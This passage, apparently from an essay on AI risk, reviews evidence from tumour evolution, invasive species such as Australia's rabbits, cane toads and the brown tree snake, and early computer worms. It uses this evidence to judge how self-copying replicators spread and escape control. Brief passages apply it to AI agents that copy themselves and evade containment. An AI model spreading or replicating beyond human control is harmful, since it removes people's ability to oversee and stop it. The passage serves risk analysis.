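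Cancer returned sooner, on average, in patients whose tumours contained a large, recent expansion. The share of small mutations confined to part of the tumour did not predict relapse, but variation in the number of copies of larger stretches of DNA did. A high level of variation, at least when measured by counting mutations, is therefore not enough to make a tumour dangerous.

Some researchers argue that many tumours evolve mostly by chance once they have formed. They proposed a test based on how common each mutation is within a tumour. If all the cells in a growing tumour divide equally fast, a mutation that arises when the tumour has a thousand cells stays at about one cell in a thousand. As the tumour grows, more mutations arise, and each new one is found in a smaller share of the cells. The number of mutations at or above a given frequency f should therefore be proportional to 1/f, with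 about twice as many above 5% as above 10%. *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors* reports that in 2016 Williams and colleagues found a close fit to this pattern in 323 of 904 tumours.

Critics replied that a good fit to the neutral model does not rule out selection. *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology* (Sud and Houlston, 2026) reviews the dispute and lists several sources of error. Simulated tumours in which some clones had an advantage of 1–5% often fitted the model's line nearly as well as neutral ones. Shallow sequencing makes the measured mutation frequencies less precise, which hides the bumps that selection would leave in their distribution. Extra chromosomes also distort the frequencies. A mutation present in every cell normally shows up in half the DNA copies, but in only a quarter if the cells have doubled their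 genome.

Timing is another problem. Williams and colleagues looked at mutations found in roughly 12–25% of DNA copies, which usually means 24–50% of cells. The faster variant in the previous section takes 145 generations to reach half the population and spends only about 12 of them in that range. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* concludes that researchers will usually look either too early to see such a variant or after it has taken over. Williams and colleagues replied that their critics' simulations relied on extreme values, or on selection so early or so weak that it made no visible difference to the tumour.

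Sud and Houlston think that a tumour's evolution need not be wholly neutral or wholly Darwinian. A tumour may evolve by drift in one region and by selection in another, and may switch between the two over time. *Clonal evolution in gastrointestinal cancers* suggests calling a pattern "neutral-like" when it fits the neutral model, which leaves open whether the model is right. This seems the safest reading of the 323 tumours.

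Observational genetics is more reliable for showing which cells share an ancestor, in what order many of the mutations arose, and which genes mutate more often than chance predicts. It cannot show directly why a particular clone grew, because cells can also differ in which genes they switch on, how close they are to a blood vessel and how hard the immune system attacks them. Sud and Houlston cite work on bowel cancer in which a cell's ancestry within the tumour seldom explained its pattern of gene activity. Some of these differences pass from a cell to its descendants without a change in DNA, so a study of mutations alone would miss them.

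### Treatment as a test of selection

Treatment comes closer to an experiment, because doctors change the conditions at a known time and can compare samples from before and after. Nowell's prediction has held up well. In some lung cancers, a mutation called T790M is rare or undetectable before treatment with drugs that block the growth receptor EGFR, but spreads through the tumour during treatment. Sud and Houlston describe similar cases in breast cancer and two kinds of leukaemia. *The evolutionary pattern of mutations in glioblastoma reveals therapy-mediated selection* reports that brain tumours appeared to fit the neutral pattern before treatment and departed from it when they returned.

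Resistant cells are often present before treatment begins, as in the earlier resistance calculation. Germain cites a study that used very sensitive methods to test patients who had not yet taken the leukaemia drug imatinib, and found mutations that make cells resistant to it.

Healthy cells undergo the same kind of selection. *Cancer treatment alters mutant selection in normal esophagus* reports sequencing of normal tissue from 70 patients who had surgery to remove oesophageal cancers. Chemotherapy combined with radiation had enlarged clones with mutations in the genes TP53 and PPM1D. One form of chemotherapy without radiation instead favoured mutations in RAC1, NFE2L2 and MTOR. Treating a tumour can therefore change which variants spread in healthy tissue.

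If killing the susceptible cells clears the way for the resistant ones, it may be better to leave some of them alive. This is the idea behind *adaptive therapy*, in which doctors stop a drug when the tumour has shrunk and resume it when the tumour has grown back. The best-known trial used abiraterone, a hormone drug, in men with advanced prostate cancer. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, planned it with a version of the logistic equation for competing types of cell. With one resistant and one sensitive type, the growth rate of the resistant cells is

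rY(1 − (Y + aS)/K).

Y is the number of resistant cells, S the number of sensitive cells and K the number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support. The factor a measures how much one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells, compared with one more resistant cell. Suppose K is 10,000 and a is 1.5. With 7,000 sensitive cells, aS is 10,500, more than K, so the resistant cells decline. If treatment cuts the sensitive cells to 1,000, a small resistant population can grow at about 85% of its maximum rate.

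Doctors tracked each tumour by measuring PSA, a blood protein that rises and falls with the amount of prostate cancer. They stopped the drug abiraterone when PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 who took the drug continuously.

| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
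| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Men whose cancer had not progressed at the time of the report | 4 | 0 |

The men on the adaptive schedule spent 46% of their time in the trial without the drug.

The differences are large, but the trial was not randomised. The researchers found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for eligible patients who had chosen standard treatment, and these patients may have differed from the volunteers in ways the records don't show. H. Mistry raised three objections to the analysis and reporting in an earlier report on the same trial, and the trial's leaders replied in *Response to Mistry* (2021). Nobody counted the resistant cells, either. The conclusion that sensitive cells held them back comes from fitting the model to PSA levels, which reflect the total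 amount of cancer.

Older trials had also switched hormone treatment on and off, on the same schedule for every patient. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that this made little or no difference to how the cancer progressed. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of the main trial, in which patients first had eight months of continuous treatment. In their simulations, this left too few sensitive cells to compete.

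A better test is under way in the ANZadapt trial, which randomly assigns patients to adaptive or continuous treatment. Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* page gives its size as 168 people, and ANZUP's entry for the trial, *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone*, lists it as in follow-up. Even if it succeeds, the approach may not suit other cancers. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) points out that it requires sensitive and resistant cells to compete for the same space or resources, and works best if resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. Doctors also need a reliable way to track the tumour, which PSA provides for prostate cancer but many other cancers lack. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* found that, in mice, one of the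 two factors limiting the benefit was how growth depended on crowding.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Almost every cancer dies with its host, and the adaptations its cells gained through mutation and selection are lost. The next patient's cancer starts from healthy cells. In the previous section's terms, an ordinary tumour has an R of zero between hosts, however fast it grows within one. A few tumour lines are exceptions because their living cells can pass from one animal to another.

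The oldest known tumour line passes between dogs during mating. Its cells carry the DNA of the dog in which the tumour began, not of the dog they grow on. Baez-Ortega and colleagues studied 546 of these tumours and estimated in 2019 that the original dog lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. They identified five likely driver mutations, all from early in the tumour's history, and found very little sign of positive selection since. The line has therefore spread around the world and lasted for thousands of years with little further adaptation that the researchers could detect in its genes.

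Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which they spread by biting each other's faces. Biologists first saw one in 1996 and the other in 2014. The first has killed most of the devils in many areas, though the species survives. The cells of this first cancer evade the immune system partly by displaying very few of the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign. The genes for these molecules are still present but switched off.

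Soft-shell clams on the Atlantic coast of North America can develop a leukaemia-like cancer. In 2015, Metzger and colleagues found that cancer cells from clams in widely separated places were almost identical and did not match the clams they came from. The cells probably travel between clams through seawater. Related cancers infect mussels and cockles, and some have crossed from one species to another.

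Biologists know of only three transmissible cancer lines in mammals outside the laboratory, one in dogs and two in Tasmanian devils. The ability to divide without limit is not enough for cancer cells to spread between animals. They also need a regular route to new hosts and a way past the hosts' immune systems, which normally destroy foreign tissue.

### Large animals and better controls

Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people and can live for 60 years or more, yet they don't get far more cancer, as they would if every cell carried the same risk of becoming cancerous. This is an example of *Peto's paradox*, named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. In 2015, Abegglen and colleagues estimated from zoo records that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11–25% of people.

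The same researchers found that elephants inherit about 20 copies of the p53 gene from each parent, while humans inherit one. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still debate how much they help prevent cancer. But elephant blood cells die more readily than human ones after radiation damages their DNA. Bertolaso and Dieli write that large, long-lived species seem to have extra defences against cancer.

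These defences only partly offset the effect of size. In 2025, Butler and colleagues compared more than 200 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and found that larger species tend to get more cancer, though elephants get less than their size would predict. Better controls are therefore possible, but they took a very long time to evolve. Animals whose controls failed early in life left fewer offspring, so selection among whole animals strengthened the controls on their cells. This is selection between groups in the sense of the Price equation, with each body as a group of cells.

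### How far tumours evolve

Biologists agree that selection occurs in tumours but disagree about how much it explains. Germain starts from a scale, proposed by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in 2009, that ranks populations by how strongly they have the features that allow selection to build something new. Godfrey-Smith proposed it because Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet, and even the cells of a healthy body meet them to some extent. At the upper end are what he called paradigm Darwinian populations, in which complex adaptations can develop through many small improvements. At the lower end, some variants outlast others but few improvements accumulate.

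Germain places tumours on six of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. The ratings are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Feature | Paradigm Darwinian population | Healthy body cells | Myeloid leukaemia | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of inheritance | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate |
| Amount of variation | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Chance that a small change has a small effect on fitness | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate |
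| Dependence of individuals on each other | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Restriction of reproduction to a few individuals | Low | High | High | Low |
| Effect of an individual's own traits on its success | Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate |

The difference between the two cancers comes largely from their stem cells. In myeloid leukaemia, a small number of stem-like cells sustain the cancer, and the rest divide only a limited number of times. A useful mutation in one of those other cells is soon lost when the cell's descendants die out. Melanoma has no such strict separation between cell types, so many more of its cells can start lasting lineages.

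Germain also argues that cancer cells depend too much on each other and on their location to compete freely. A cell that attracts new blood vessels feeds its neighbours as well as itself, so it gains little advantage over them. A cell may also become stem-like just because of where it is in the tissue.

According to Germain, the best-known abilities of cancer cells support this, because most of them took only one step to acquire. More than half of all tumours have a mutated TP53, and damage to one of the cell's two copies is often enough, since the faulty protein interferes with the normal one. Cells resist drugs by dividing rarely, as stem cells do, by pumping the drug out with pumps that some healthy cells already use, or by losing the molecule that the drug targets. Melanoma cells invade other tissue by reactivating a migration program used in the embryo. In each case, the change spread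 through selection, but it was so easy to make and worked so well because of how healthy cells are built.

For comparison, Germain imagines a cell with several copies of the p53 gene, which would have to lose them one after another through repeated rounds of selection. Elephants come close to this, and their low rate of cancer fits Germain's view that a control with a single point of failure takes very little evolution to defeat.

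Germain concedes that it can take several rounds of selection to produce resistance to several drugs in succession, or to produce a whole cancer when it doesn't depend on a few stem cells. But even in these cases, selection explains how the abilities came together in one lineage, not how any of them works. Germain also sets transmissible cancers aside as special cases, although they have had more time to evolve than other tumours. The dog tumour's long history without much detectable selection, if anything, supports Germain's argument.

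The philosophers Christopher Lean and Anya Plutynski replied in *The Evolution of Failure* (2016). They agree that cancer cells take over signalling pathways that evolved because they helped the whole animal. But they see this as part of an evolutionary explanation, because selection among animals made cells so flexible and easy to redirect. They also argue that selection and chance act on cancer at more than one level, so whether a tumour counts as a paradigm Darwinian population depends on the scale and the trait being considered. For example, cells that attract blood vessels may gain nothing over their neighbours within one region of a tumour, but a region with a good blood supply can outgrow a region without one.

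The later TRACERx results partly support each side. Tumours had an average of seven driver mutations, and selection continued in the branches, which suggests more accumulation than one would expect from Germain's emphasis on single steps. But most of these mutations break an existing part of the cell, keep it switched on or make extra copies of it, and none builds a new organ or sense. Lean and Plutynski seem right that selection among cells is often repeated and important, and Germain seems right that it has produced very little that is new.

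If so, the second premise of the argument from precedent omits the abilities that a tumour's cells inherit ready-made, such as migrating through tissue, expelling toxins and attracting blood vessels. Copying, heritable variation and weak controls allow a tumour to spread, but much of the harm it does depends on these inherited abilities. By the same reasoning, a population of AI agents would need little evolution of its own to become harmful if the first agents to be copied could already do most of what spreading requires.

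## Field evidence on invasive species

An invading species, like a tumour's first cell, arrives with most of the abilities it needs. Rabbits could dig burrows and breed quickly long before anyone shipped them to Australia. Evidence about failures is rare for tumours, but people have often recorded failed introductions of species. Ecologists can therefore estimate how often an introduced species spreads, as well as describe what happens when it does.

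### Stages of an invasion and the tens rule

Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) divide an invasion into four stages in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. People first transport a species beyond its natural range, then introduce it by releasing it or letting it escape. The species becomes established if its population persists without new arrivals, and some established species go on to spread. Roy and colleagues call a species invasive only if it has spread and someone has documented harm to nature.

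In 1986, the biologists Williamson and Brown suggested that about 10% of species get through each step of an invasion, an estimate now known as the *tens rule*. Of 1,000 species that people transport, about 100 would reach the wild, ten would establish populations and one would become a pest. Williamson later treated any share between 5% and 20% as consistent with the rule.

*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) collected 74 tests of the tens rule and found success rates in Williamson's range in only 28% of them. The rule does worst for vertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) found that about half of the introduced species established populations and about half of those spread, so about a quarter of introduced vertebrates spread, compared with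 the 1% that the rule predicts.

The share of established alien plants that are invasive varies from place to place. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) found that on average 17% of a country's established alien plants were invasive, and 25% of a continent's. In well-sampled regions the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, and it was higher on islands and in the tropics. The share also depends on the list used. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database has 2,924 invasive plants, while Roy and colleagues count 1,061, or 6% of all established alien plants. The two lists probably differ in how much evidence of harm they require.

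The share of introduced species that establish in the wild also rises with time. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental plant species grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 5.3% had established and 1.8% had become weeds. Of the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, 31% had established and 11% were weeds. Among the more recent arrivals, the share that had established works out at 2.4%. Many of the later arrivals have probably not had time to spread, though the early ones may have been hardier plants.

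*Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species are invasive. That is about 10%, which fits the tens rule. But researchers expect another 5,907 species to become weeds, which would raise the share to about a third, well above the rule's 10%.

### How famous invasions mislead

Counting by species hides repeated failures by the same species. The rabbit counts as a success in Australia, although settlers had imported rabbits more than 90 times before the introduction that led to the invasion. The success rate is one out of one if we count species, but about one in 90 if we count importations. The second figure is the one needed to judge the risk of a single release, but people remember the first. Birds have a better record, but *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a worldwide data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions, or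 51%, did not lead to an established population.

The species people introduce are also not a random sample. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that people were far more likely to introduce mammals that breed fast and have long reproductive lives, and that high reproductive output also helps a species establish and spread. Success rates among introduced mammals are therefore a poor guide to mammals in general. Jeschke and Strayer point out that people had introduced only about 5% of the vertebrates native to Europe or North America to the other continent.

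Measured success rates may also be too high, because a few escaped animals that die within a week usually leave no record. Time lags make the rates too low, because some species that haven't spread yet will do so later. Estimates of the chance that an introduced species will spread range from about 1% to 25%, so no single base rate can be applied to a different kind of replicator. Most introductions fail, but not reliably enough to expect that thousands of them all will.

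### Why some introductions succeed

The best-documented general cause of invasion success is *propagule pressure*, ecologists' term for the number of individuals released together with the number of releases. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found that larger releases were consistently more likely to establish. In 11 experiments with suitable data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of success by about 11. For example, if ten founders had a 30% chance, a hundred would have about an 83% chance. The number released mattered most between 10 and 100, roughly the range in which a group becomes too large for bad luck to wipe it out.

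Cassey and colleagues found the effect in both experiments and worldwide surveys, so it is unlikely to result from researchers reusing the same records of birds released in New Zealand, as some critics had suspected. The effect was weaker in analyses that included other factors, so part of it may be due to traits such as fertility. It also has exceptions. In 1905, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades their descendants had spread across Europe.

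A species may also do well because it has left its predators, parasites and diseases behind, an idea called *enemy release*. Jeschke and colleagues compared the support for this and five other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Number of tests | Tests that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Established invaders make it easier for others to invade | 30 | 77% |
| Invaders have traits, such as poisons, that native species have never met | 23 | 74% |
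| Invaders benefit from the absence of enemies | 106 | 54% |
| Ecosystems with more species resist invasion better | 129 | 29% |
| About 10% of species pass each stage | 74 | 28% |
| Islands are easier to invade than continents | 9 | 11% |

The 54% support for enemy release is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the tests measured whether invaders had fewer parasites or less damage than some other group, and only 22 measured whether the invaders benefited. Support for all six hypotheses was lower in later studies than in earlier ones. Jeschke and colleagues suggest this is because journals favour positive results for new ideas and researchers first notice an effect in the species where it is strongest. The result for islands comes from only nine tests, mostly of birds, and the newer plant data contradict it.

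Some species succeed because the new place already suits them. The same species can do great harm in one region and little in another that looks similar. According to Roy and colleagues, the sea walnut, a jelly-like animal, helped cause the collapse of anchovy stocks in the Black Sea but not in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. The myxoma virus, which Australian scientists hoped would kill rabbits, spread poorly in its first field trials. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, those trials were in very dry country without mosquitoes, which carry the virus. In December 1950 the virus began to spread from trial sites in the wetter Murray Valley and crossed much of south-eastern Australia in one summer.

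A species can also be present for decades before it spreads. Roy and colleagues mention that the spread may begin when an animal that carries the species' seeds arrives or when a competitor disappears. Sometimes the delay may only be apparent, since exponential growth from a few individuals looks flat for a long time. Sometimes the species has changed somewhat between arriving and spreading.

### Australia's rabbits

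The First Fleet brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788. Over the next seventy years, settlers imported many more and released at least 30% of the consignments into the wild. Some formed local populations, often with the tameness, unusual coat colours or floppy ears of domestic breeds, but none of these populations spread across the country.

In 1859, a settler named Thomas Austin asked relatives in Somerset for rabbits to hunt on his estate, Barwon Park, near Geelong. According to a later family account, they sent thirteen, of which six were young wild rabbits taken from their nests and seven were grey rabbits that villagers had kept in hutches. Twenty-four arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day, so they had probably bred on the way. By 1865, Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on the estate. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest known rate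 for any introduced mammal, and in fifty years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, investigated why this introduction succeeded after many others had failed. By then, sheep and cattle pastures gave rabbits food, and farmers killed their predators. If these changes alone had set off the invasion, several of the existing local populations should have expanded at about the same time, whereas most of today's rabbits should descend from the new arrivals if those rabbits were different from the earlier ones.

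The researchers compared the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one genetic group found across thousands of kilometres. Four rabbits from Sydney were mostly of domestic descent, and one from nearby Cattai came from a separate British introduction. Within the large group, genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if small numbers of rabbits repeatedly founded new populations at the edge of the range. DNA inherited only from the mother suggested about five founding females. The group's closest British relatives lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the wild rabbits.

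Alves and colleagues make a strong case that the invading rabbits had a single main origin. An earlier genetic study had concluded that the rabbits came from several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that the study included no rabbits from Britain, France or domestic breeds, and that its large Sydney sample may have hidden signs that the animals spread from one place.

Their explanation for why Austin's rabbits succeeded is less certain. They think wild ancestry gave the rabbits an advantage, since domestic rabbits differ from wild ones in colour, body size and fear of predators. There is some support for this from Tasmania and New Zealand, where rabbits had lived for decades without becoming serious pests. Their numbers exploded in the 1860s, around the time that rabbits with wild ancestry arrived. But the study included only two rabbits from Tasmania and five from New Zealand, and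 it did not measure whether wild ancestry helped a rabbit survive.

The invasion might also have had a single origin if conditions had improved everywhere and Austin's rabbits had started spreading first. By the time another population was ready to expand, rabbits from Barwon Park might already have filled the surrounding land. Alves and colleagues suggest something similar for the Cattai rabbits, which may have arrived when the area was already full. The most likely explanation is that farming made Australia easier to invade and that a partly wild stock was better able to take advantage of the change.

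### Cane toads at the moving front

The choice of founders can matter a lot, as it did with rabbits, but an invader can also change as it spreads. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that cane toads advanced 1–15 kilometres a year in the decades after their release in 1935, and later reached 55–60 kilometres a year. On average, toads moved less than 10 metres a night in areas they had long occupied and more than 200 metres at the front.

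The standard model of a spreading population predicts a constant speed. In the version that the statistician Ronald Fisher and others worked out in 1937, the front advances at

speed = 2√(rD).

Here r is the growth rate at low density and D measures how quickly individuals scatter. D rises with the square of the distance each individual moves, so doubling that distance doubles the speed of the front. Europe's muskrats fitted the model well. When the biologist J. G. Skellam plotted the square root of the area they occupied against time, he got a straight line, which means the edge moved at a steady pace. The toads' acceleration suggests that r, D or the land ahead of them was changing.

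D can change through *spatial sorting*. The toads that travel farthest in each generation end up at the front, where their only potential mates are other toads that travelled far. Their offspring tend to inherit long-distance movement, and the farthest-moving of those offspring form the next front. *Tumor Evolution in Space*, which applies the same idea to moving cancer cells, notes that this can happen even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones. Sorting alone therefore isn't selection in the sense used here. However, the front may also be less crowded, which would give fast toads more surviving offspring.

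Several kinds of evidence support an inherited change in how toads move. Researchers raised the offspring of toads from different areas under the same conditions, and the offspring differed in how far and how straight they moved, as their parents had. *The accelerating anuran* reports regional differences in both wild and captive-raised toads filmed hopping along a raceway. These results make it unlikely that open country or good weather alone explains why toads at the front move so far.

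The results don't show how much of the invasion's acceleration came from evolution. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* notes that laboratory experiments have confirmed the theory but that field studies have generally relied on less direct evidence. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) describes one such experiment, in which bean beetles spread through identical artificial landscapes. The researchers disrupted the sorting of fast and slow beetles in some populations. After ten generations, the populations with normal sorting had spread only 8.9% farther, but the distance they covered was 41 times more variable. Invasions can therefore turn out very differently even in identical landscapes, and the toads' invasion of Australia happened only once.

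Evolution does not always speed up an invasion. *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs* points out that harmful mutations can build up during an invasion and slow it. Individuals that put more into movement may also have less left for reproduction, which lowers r while D rises.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake is native to Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands, Indonesia and northern and eastern Australia. It reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* puts the number of founders at ten or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female. By the 1980s the snake lived in all of the island's land habitats, with more than 50 per hectare in places, according to *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals and consequences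 for management*.

The snakes didn't need to breed unusually fast to reach these numbers. Guam covers 541 square kilometres, so 50 snakes per hectare over the whole island, which is surely too high, would be about 2.7 million. A population that began with ten snakes and grew 37% a year would reach that total in forty years.

*Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* reports that the snake made every native forest bird either disappear from the island or become too rare to play its former role in the forest. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct. By the mid-1980s, native insect-eating birds had disappeared from most of the island. *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* reports that two species remain in small pockets, a starling on an Air Force base and a swiftlet in three caves.

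Saipan, Tinian and Rota serve as an approximate control group for Guam. They lie within 120 miles of it and have similar forest, temperature and rainfall, but have not lost birds on a comparable scale. Guam's starlings survive in an area where people trap the snakes, which is further evidence that the snakes caused the losses. The losses affect the forest because birds are the main seed dispersers for about 70% of its roughly 45 native tree species. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* reports that introduced birds have not replaced the lost species in this role.

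### Feral descendants of domesticated animals

Farm animals and pets can be successful invaders, even if domestic ancestry held Australia's early rabbits back. *Biological Invasions*, a US Forest Service overview, cites pigs as an example of farm animals that become serious pests when they live wild. Sailors left goats on islands for meat, and the goats' descendants have stripped many of those islands of vegetation.

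Cats are the closest comparison, because they reached Australia in the same year as the first rabbits. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* reports that they had spread across 90% of the continent by the late nineteenth century. Settlers helped them spread because they valued cats as companions and as hunters of rats and mice. Cats have also done well where few people live. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* reports that weather station staff brought some to Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, in 1949 to catch mice. By 1975 the island had more than 2,000 cats, which were killing over 45,000 birds a year.

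Domestication seems to limit spread when it has removed abilities that the animal needs in the wild. People kept cats largely for their hunting, so they had little reason to breed that ability out. Tame white rabbits with floppy ears are easier for predators to catch than wary grey ones. Alves and colleagues note that feral rabbits of domestic origin thrive mostly on islands, where they face fewer predators and competitors.

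Even in rabbits, domestication did not permanently prevent survival in the wild or invasion. Sydney's rabbits still have mostly domestic ancestry after more than two centuries, so they could survive in the wild, though they didn't spread far. The rabbits that invaded the rest of the mainland had a mix of wild and substantial domestic ancestry. So calling a replicator domesticated, as Boudry does with AI systems, doesn't establish which abilities it has kept or whether it could regain the others by mixing with wilder stock.

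These comparisons are loose because people introduced cats, pigs and goats in different numbers and places. Nobody has released wild and domestic stocks of each animal together on a continent to see which spreads.

### Species, extinctions and costs worldwide

According to Roy and colleagues, people have established more than 37,000 species outside their natural ranges, and researchers now record about 200 new ones a year. More than 3,500 of the established species, a little under 10%, have documented harmful effects on nature. The share varies from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates. These figures are probably underestimates, since many species have never been studied closely.

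Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of animals and plants worldwide, and were the only known cause of 16%. In most of the extinctions they contributed to, other causes such as hunting or habitat loss also played a part. Of the extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause, 90% happened on islands.

Roy and colleagues estimate that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, 92% of it from damage and 8% from spending on control. They think this is a gross underestimate, and report that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. All such totals are rough. Alves and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.288 trillion over fifty years, only about three times the figure for 2019 alone, so studies evidently differ a great deal in which costs they include.

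### What has stopped invasions

Eradication usually works on islands. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, with the best results against vertebrates. On Marion Island, scientists released a cat virus in 1977, and within five years the cat population had fallen to about 600. Hunters and trappers removed the rest, and the island has had no cats since 1991.

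People tend to attempt eradication where they expect it to succeed, and the sea around an island keeps new animals out afterwards, so the 88% doesn't apply to invasions in general. Roy and colleagues consider large-scale eradication infeasible in many cases, and report that most attempts to eradicate or contain invaders in the sea and connected waterways have failed. They rate prevention as the cheapest approach, yet 83% of countries have no national law aimed specifically at invasive species. The United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves Guam, to keep the invasive snake already established there from spreading, yet snakes that probably came from the island have turned up as far away as Spain.

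Fences failed to stop Australia's rabbits, but *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the myxoma virus reduced their numbers by more than 90%. This is the clearest evidence from these cases that an enemy can suppress an invasive species. It doesn't prove that the rabbits had spread because they left their enemies behind, since the virus came from South American rabbits and was new to the species that invaded Australia.

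Within two years, both the virus and the rabbits were evolving. The virus had produced many variants, most of them milder than the strain scientists had released. The usual explanation is that a rabbit that dies quickly gives mosquitoes less time to pick up the virus, so a somewhat milder strain can infect more rabbits. Rabbits that could survive the disease had more offspring.

To tell the two changes apart, the virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues collected young wild rabbits after successive yearly outbreaks and infected them with the same weakened field strain of the virus. The share that died fell from one outbreak to the next, so the rabbits must have changed. Later researchers had to use more dangerous strains to detect further increases in resistance.

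The earlier calculation of partial control predicts this resistance, but here the control was a virus, which also replicated and evolved under selection. The virus still gave farmers and wildlife years of relief, and scientists later added a second rabbit virus. But *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that rabbits still affect 322 threatened Australian species and cost farmers more than A$200 million a year. Landholders continue to poison rabbits and destroy their warrens.

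### Evolution after arrival, or fitness beforehand

Biologists usually can't tell from field records whether an invader succeeded because it was already well suited to its new home or because it adapted after it arrived. They rarely have good samples of the founders, and the environment often changes at the same time as the population.

Alves and colleagues suggest two ways wild ancestry may have helped rabbits invade Australia. Wild rabbits may have arrived with better camouflage and more fear of predators than domestic rabbits. They may also have carried more genetic variation, which would have helped later generations adapt. Australia's rabbits have since changed shape in ways that help them cope with heat, so some adaptation did follow. But the population reached the thousands within three years, which left little time for evolution to have started the invasion.

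The evidence for evolution after arrival is better for toads, because toads at the invasion front differ from toads in the areas settled first, even when raised in the same conditions. It is still unclear how much of the difference came from new mutations and how much from variation the first toads brought with them. Either way, the toads were spreading before they became fast.

On Guam, the snake could have done all its damage without evolving, because it already climbed trees and hunted at night, and the island's birds had evolved without a predator like it. An invasion, like an outbreak of identical computer worms, may therefore do great harm without heritable variation. Variation seems to matter more later, when it can speed up the spread, as in the toads, or help the invader survive attempts at control, as in the myxoma-resistant rabbits.

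## Incident records of computer worms

Outbreaks of computer worms show how far a replicator with almost no heritable variation can spread by copying itself when controls are weak. Network logs often date the spread to the minute, while ecologists can rarely date the spread of rabbits or toads that precisely. The logs are less reliable for counting infected machines, and some of the best-known totals are rough estimates.

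### The accident at Xerox PARC

The first well-documented accident came from a program meant to be useful. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine and keeping a list of the others. If one segment stopped communicating, the rest treated it as failed, found an idle machine and sent it a copy of the program. This was meant to keep the worm at a constant size, so a worm of three segments should have stayed at three. The worm could start only on a machine that reported that it was idle, and it contained no code for writing to disks.

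Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The rule that kept the worm running when a machine failed also kept it spreading as each new machine crashed, because the surviving segments treated every crash as a missing segment and looked for a replacement.

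Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them all off. The researchers had vaguely worried about this kind of event and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network and every running segment of the worm stopped, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building. Failed attempts at copying had crashed these machines, and none of them held a working copy, so a count of working copies would have badly understated the damage.

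Shoch and Hupp found other ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. For example, if someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, each segment of a two-segment worm lost contact with the other and replaced it, which left two worms when the cable was reconnected. They made the segments exchange more information, and made a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others. They also wrote a separate program that monitored the worm's total size and could shrink or stop it. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

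### The Morris worm

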